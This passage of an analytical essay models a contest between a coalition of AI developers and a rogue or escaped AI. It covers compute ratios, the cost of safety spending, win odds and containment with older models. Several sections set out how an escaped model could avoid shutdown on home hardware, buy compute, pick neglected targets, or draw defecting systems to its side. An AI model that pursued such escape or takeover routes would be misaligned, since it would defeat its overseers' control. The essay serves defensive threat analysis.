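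Better algorithms can help either side. If the coalition kept a year of algorithmic progress secret, at 3.2-fold a year, a compute ratio of 100 would become an effective compute ratio of 320. Pilz and colleagues observe that such secrecy has grown. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, so new methods now spread mostly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Secrecy does not protect against an escaped model that could read its developer's code.

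### The safety handicap

The coalition has to supervise its own AI systems and keep them aligned with its aims, which takes compute and time. A coalition that spent half of its training compute on safety would have h = 2, which reduces a compute ratio of 100 to a ratio of 50. With the Connect Four exponent, β = 0.55, its chance of winning a single engagement would fall from 93% to 90%. Under logarithmic returns, spending compute on safety lowers capability only slightly, for the same reason that a lead in compute adds little capability.

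If the coalition pauses while the rogue keeps growing 15-fold a year (g = 15), a two-week pause divides the ratio by 1.11, taking it from 100 to 90. A three-month pause divides it by 1.97, or about half, and a full year divides it by 15. If the rogue's hardware is fixed and only its algorithms improve, by 3.2-fold a year, a three-month pause takes the ratio from 100 to 75. That is still about half of the 147 it would have reached without the pause.

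The formula probably overstates how much the coalition loses by briefly pausing training. New chips keep arriving and researchers keep working during the pause, and the coalition can use the chips and the research in its next run.

A tenfold handicap is much more serious. It corresponds to spending 90% of training compute on safety, or to a delay of about ten months. The coalition might face this handicap unintentionally if it did not trust its newest models and had to rely on ones from ten months earlier. Pilz and colleagues warn that the gap between leading developers and others could narrow if the leaders put safety ahead of new abilities, but they don't estimate by how much. The rogue might have a handicap too, since it would want any successor it trained to share its goals, which is also an alignment problem.

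Skipping safety work could reduce the coalition's compute advantage far more than devoting compute to safety would. Suppose the coalition has 100 units of hardware to the rogue's one, and the AI systems running on a tenth of the coalition's hardware side with the rogue. The ratio falls from 100 to 90/11, or about 8. If the systems on half of its hardware change sides, the ratio falls to about 1. Devoting half of all training compute to safety leaves a ratio of 50, so even a modest chance of large-scale defection would justify devoting a large share of compute to safety.

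### Three cases worked through

The table applies the odds formula to three cases, using the exponents from Connect Four (β = 0.55) and Hex (β = 1.3) as the ends of each range. The last column is for a coalition that must win all nine engagements.

| Case | Effective ratio | Coalition wins one engagement | Coalition wins nine in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue trains separately on 1% of the compute | 100 | 93% to 99.7% | 50% to 98% |
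| Escaped copy, on the day it escapes | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Escaped copy, against a successor with ten times the effective compute | 10 | 78% to 95% | 11% to 64% |
| Separate training, with a tenfold safety handicap | 10 | 78% to 95% | 11% to 64% |

In the first case the rogue is weak relative to its opponents, but its absolute level of ability could be high. With the chip speed and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, 160,000 chips could perform the computation used to train GPT-4 in four to ten days. If a harm requires only a fixed level of ability, a rogue with 1% of today's hardware may well reach that level.

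An escaped copy is most dangerous early on. At g = 15, the coalition needs about ten months to build a successor with ten times the effective compute. Three months after the escape, the coalition's chance of winning an engagement is still only 59% to 71%. It could move faster by suspending its other research. Final runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so putting all of it into one run would let the coalition train a model with roughly ten times the FLOP on its existing hardware. But it would have to give up its experiments and rush out a much stronger model just after losing control of the previous one. If the successor also escaped, the ratio would return to 1.

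The tenfold handicap gives the same odds, but the coalition has more ways to improve them. Its models have 100 times the embodied compute of the rogue's, and the ratio is only 10 because the coalition holds its own systems back. If supervision held them back less, the ratio could return to 100 without new hardware. The coalition could also drop the handicap in an emergency, at the risk of creating a second rogue.

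### Copies as well as quality

These odds compare one model with another, but the coalition can also run more copies, an advantage that grows in proportion to its hardware. Against an escaped copy, a coalition with 100 times the hardware could run 100 instances of the same model for each one the rogue runs. The table lists this case as parity, which understates the coalition's position.

How much a coalition gains from running more copies of a model depends on how well the copies' work adds up. Suppose that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, N^κ × C^β, where N is the number of copies, C is the effective compute behind the model, and κ and β measure the returns to each. If κ = 1, 100 copies beat one copy of the same model 99% of the time. If κ = 0.5, because copies duplicate one another's work or have to coordinate, they win 91% of the time. Nobody has measured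 κ for a conflict between AI systems. It is probably close to 1 for searching millions of files for software flaws, and close to 0 for a problem that a single insight solves.

The coalition would have to take those copies away from other work. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough compute to deploy tens of millions of digital workers, although only on a narrow set of tasks. By May 2026 it found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so little of this compute is idle. By the same estimate, a rogue with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute could run a few hundred thousand workers, which is small compared with the coalition's workforce but very large for a criminal organisation.

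The copies would also become harder to shut down. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. An escaped model that nobody could improve would fall behind, but an equally capable model could soon run on a home computer, where no cloud company can switch it off.

### Time to prepare defences

In Pilz and colleagues' simple model of how abilities spread, cheaper chips and better algorithms steadily raise the performance that a dollar of training compute buys. One result is an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The other is a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys better performance each year, and this benefits the largest developers too.

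They follow one ability through three stages. At first, only the developers with the largest budgets can train a model that has it. Later a medium-sized company can, and eventually an individual can. By then, the largest developers have models with new abilities that nobody else's models have. This is why they expect the leaders to have time to prepare defences.

At a compute ratio of R = 100, the coalition's lead is 1.7 years if the rogue's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and about four years if only its algorithms improve. A tenfold handicap to the coalition halves both figures. The coalition has no lead in the abilities an escaped copy already has, which is a strong reason to prepare defences before a model is finished and to guard its parameters closely.

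Pilz and colleagues also list ways the lead could be wasted. Without rigorous testing, a developer may learn what its model can do only after the public has access to it. Some dangerous abilities may need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. For abilities like that, 1% of the coalition's compute is enough, so the ratio gives no protection.

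Companies may not build defences unless governments pay them to, and some defences would need legal permission. An AI that protects a power grid might need access to sensitive networks and authority to act without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation might require reading their private messages. A coalition of governments and firms could spend much of its 1.7 years settling such questions, while a rogue AI would not need anyone's permission to act.

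### Containment with older models

Some people who are optimistic about containment argue that if a model's usefulness grows as the logarithm of its training compute, a rogue model one generation ahead is only slightly more useful than the last version its developers trusted. On this view, the defenders can win by running many more copies of the trusted version on their much larger stock of hardware.

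We can test this with the strength formula. The table gives the coalition's chance of winning one engagement against an escaped frontier model when the defenders use either the same model or an older one with a tenth of the effective compute.

| Defenders for each copy the rogue runs | β = 0.55, κ = 1 | β = 0.55, κ = 0.5 | β = 1.3, κ = 1 | β = 1.3, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of the same model | 99% | 91% | 99% | 91% |
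| 100 copies of the older model | 97% | 74% | 83% | 33% |
| 10 copies of the older model | 74% | 47% | 33% | 14% |

The argument works if numbers count fully and skill counts for less, as in the first column, but fails if skill is as decisive as in Hex and copies add up poorly. A high β helps a coalition that has the better model but hurts one that relies on an older model. If the coalition can free only a tenth of its hardware for defence, as in the bottom row, the optimistic result holds only in the most favourable column.

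The formula also assumes that an older model differs from the rogue only in degree. If the older model is not capable enough to do something the rogue can do, more copies may not help. The defenders might have to use older models anyway, since they would have reason to distrust every copy of a model that had just gone rogue.

### Limits to what intelligence can do

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the relevant contest is between an AI with its own long-term plans and humans with AI tools. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They think the second firm would have little or no advantage, because long-range strategy is hard for everyone. Events far in the future depend on too many people and accidents, so beyond some point a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule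 of thumb.

As evidence, they cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If raw information processing were the key to strategy, they reason, top executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

That evidence is weak. Boards choose executives for experience, connections and persuasiveness as well as for reasoning, so the scores don't show what a much more intelligent person with those qualities would achieve. The scores also cover only humans. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI would need only one domain in which elaborate strategy is worthwhile, so the essay would have to rule out all of them.

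A long plan also consists largely of short steps. An AI that was better at each step, such as writing an exploit or a persuasive email, could carry out an ordinary plan unusually well without being brilliant at strategy. Barak and Edelman expected training on distant rewards to be difficult, because the learning signal may weaken exponentially with the number of steps. Since then, the tasks models can complete have quickly become longer, so this difficulty has not stopped progress on tasks that last hours, though it may still matter for plans that last years.

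Unpredictability lowers β, so it would help the coalition if the rogue had the better model. But if the coalition had the better model, as in the first case above, unpredictability would reduce the coalition's advantage in skill and make it depend more on numbers and institutions.

Barak and Edelman also use scaling laws to argue that self-improvement is limited. If progress comes mainly from more compute, an AI cannot become much stronger just by rewriting its own code, and it has to acquire hardware. This is the optimists' best argument about a rogue AI with 1% of the hardware. It weakens to the extent that better algorithms keep multiplying effective compute by about three each year, since a rogue AI could find some of those algorithms itself.

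Defenders with AI tools could write far more software with mathematical proofs of its security, a defense that doesn't depend on who is smarter. It would protect against human criminals as much as against AI. Extra intelligence doesn't help an attacker against a correct proof, although it might help the attacker find something the proof doesn't cover, such as an employee with a password.

### Who chooses the terrain

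The 2026 online essay that valued a tenfold increase in effective compute at about 50 IQ points gives a much more pessimistic view of conflict. Its author argues that because IQ behaves like a logarithm of compute, the outcome depends on the difference between the opponents' IQs, so IQ 200 beats IQ 100 about as reliably as IQ 1,000 beats IQ 900. Someone 100 points ahead can find tasks that they do reliably and the other side reliably fails, and can steer the conflict towards those tasks. The author concludes that even an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its developers failed to align it.

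The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a contest that depends on the capability gap also depends on the ratio of compute. A coalition with a hundred times the compute has an AI 100 points ahead, so the argument favours the coalition. The frightening conclusion applies to people who face a superior AI without one of their own.

A defender usually cannot decide where an attack will come, so a rogue AI may be able to choose the target even if it is less capable than the coalition. In the chess experiments with missing pieces, the weaker player did best by simplifying the position, and a rogue could likewise pick a target that requires little skill and that the coalition has neglected. The coalition gets to choose only when it goes on the offensive, for instance by hunting for the rogue's servers or cutting off its money, so its compute advantage helps more there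 than in waiting to respond.

According to the essay, AI gains 100 IQ points in about two years at recent rates. If AI systems began to speed up their own development, the same gain might take a year or six months, and alignment research would have to speed up equally to keep pace. A coalition that refused to deploy models it could not align would then have a larger safety handicap. At g = 15, falling two years behind divides the ratio by 225, which more than cancels the hundredfold advantage.

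### Small advantages that add up

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the claim that diminishing returns will keep AI weak. In Ramez Naam's version of that claim, the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could at least copy itself, and that it could also acquire more hardware, which the argument holds fixed.

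He also disputes the assumption that a small gain in ability has small consequences. The chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, would have had an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882. It would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time, if every game is treated as a win or a loss, though draws are common at that level. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about trading and lawsuits, where someone slightly better than every rival can take most of the reward.

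This reasoning is about AI systems against unaided humans. When both sides have AI, the advantage accumulates for the side that is ahead. In a long struggle with many engagements, a hundredfold compute lead would favor the coalition, unless it had to win every engagement.

Gwern's comparison of human and cat brains is closer to the running example, since humans have about 86 billion neurons and cats about 760 million, a ratio of 113. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans still ended up in control of the planet. But as in the comparison with chimpanzees, much of the human lead may come from culture, which the coalition's model and the rogue AI would share. A hundredfold ratio in compute between them therefore probably means much less than a similar ratio in neurons between a person and a cat.

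His point about hardware challenges the coalition more directly, because a rogue that earned or stole money could buy more compute and so lower R. To cut R from 100 to 10, it would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. At the rental prices above, that would cost $21 billion to $42 billion a year. Very few suppliers could provide that much, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the coalition would have to watch only a handful of sellers to see such a purchase coming.
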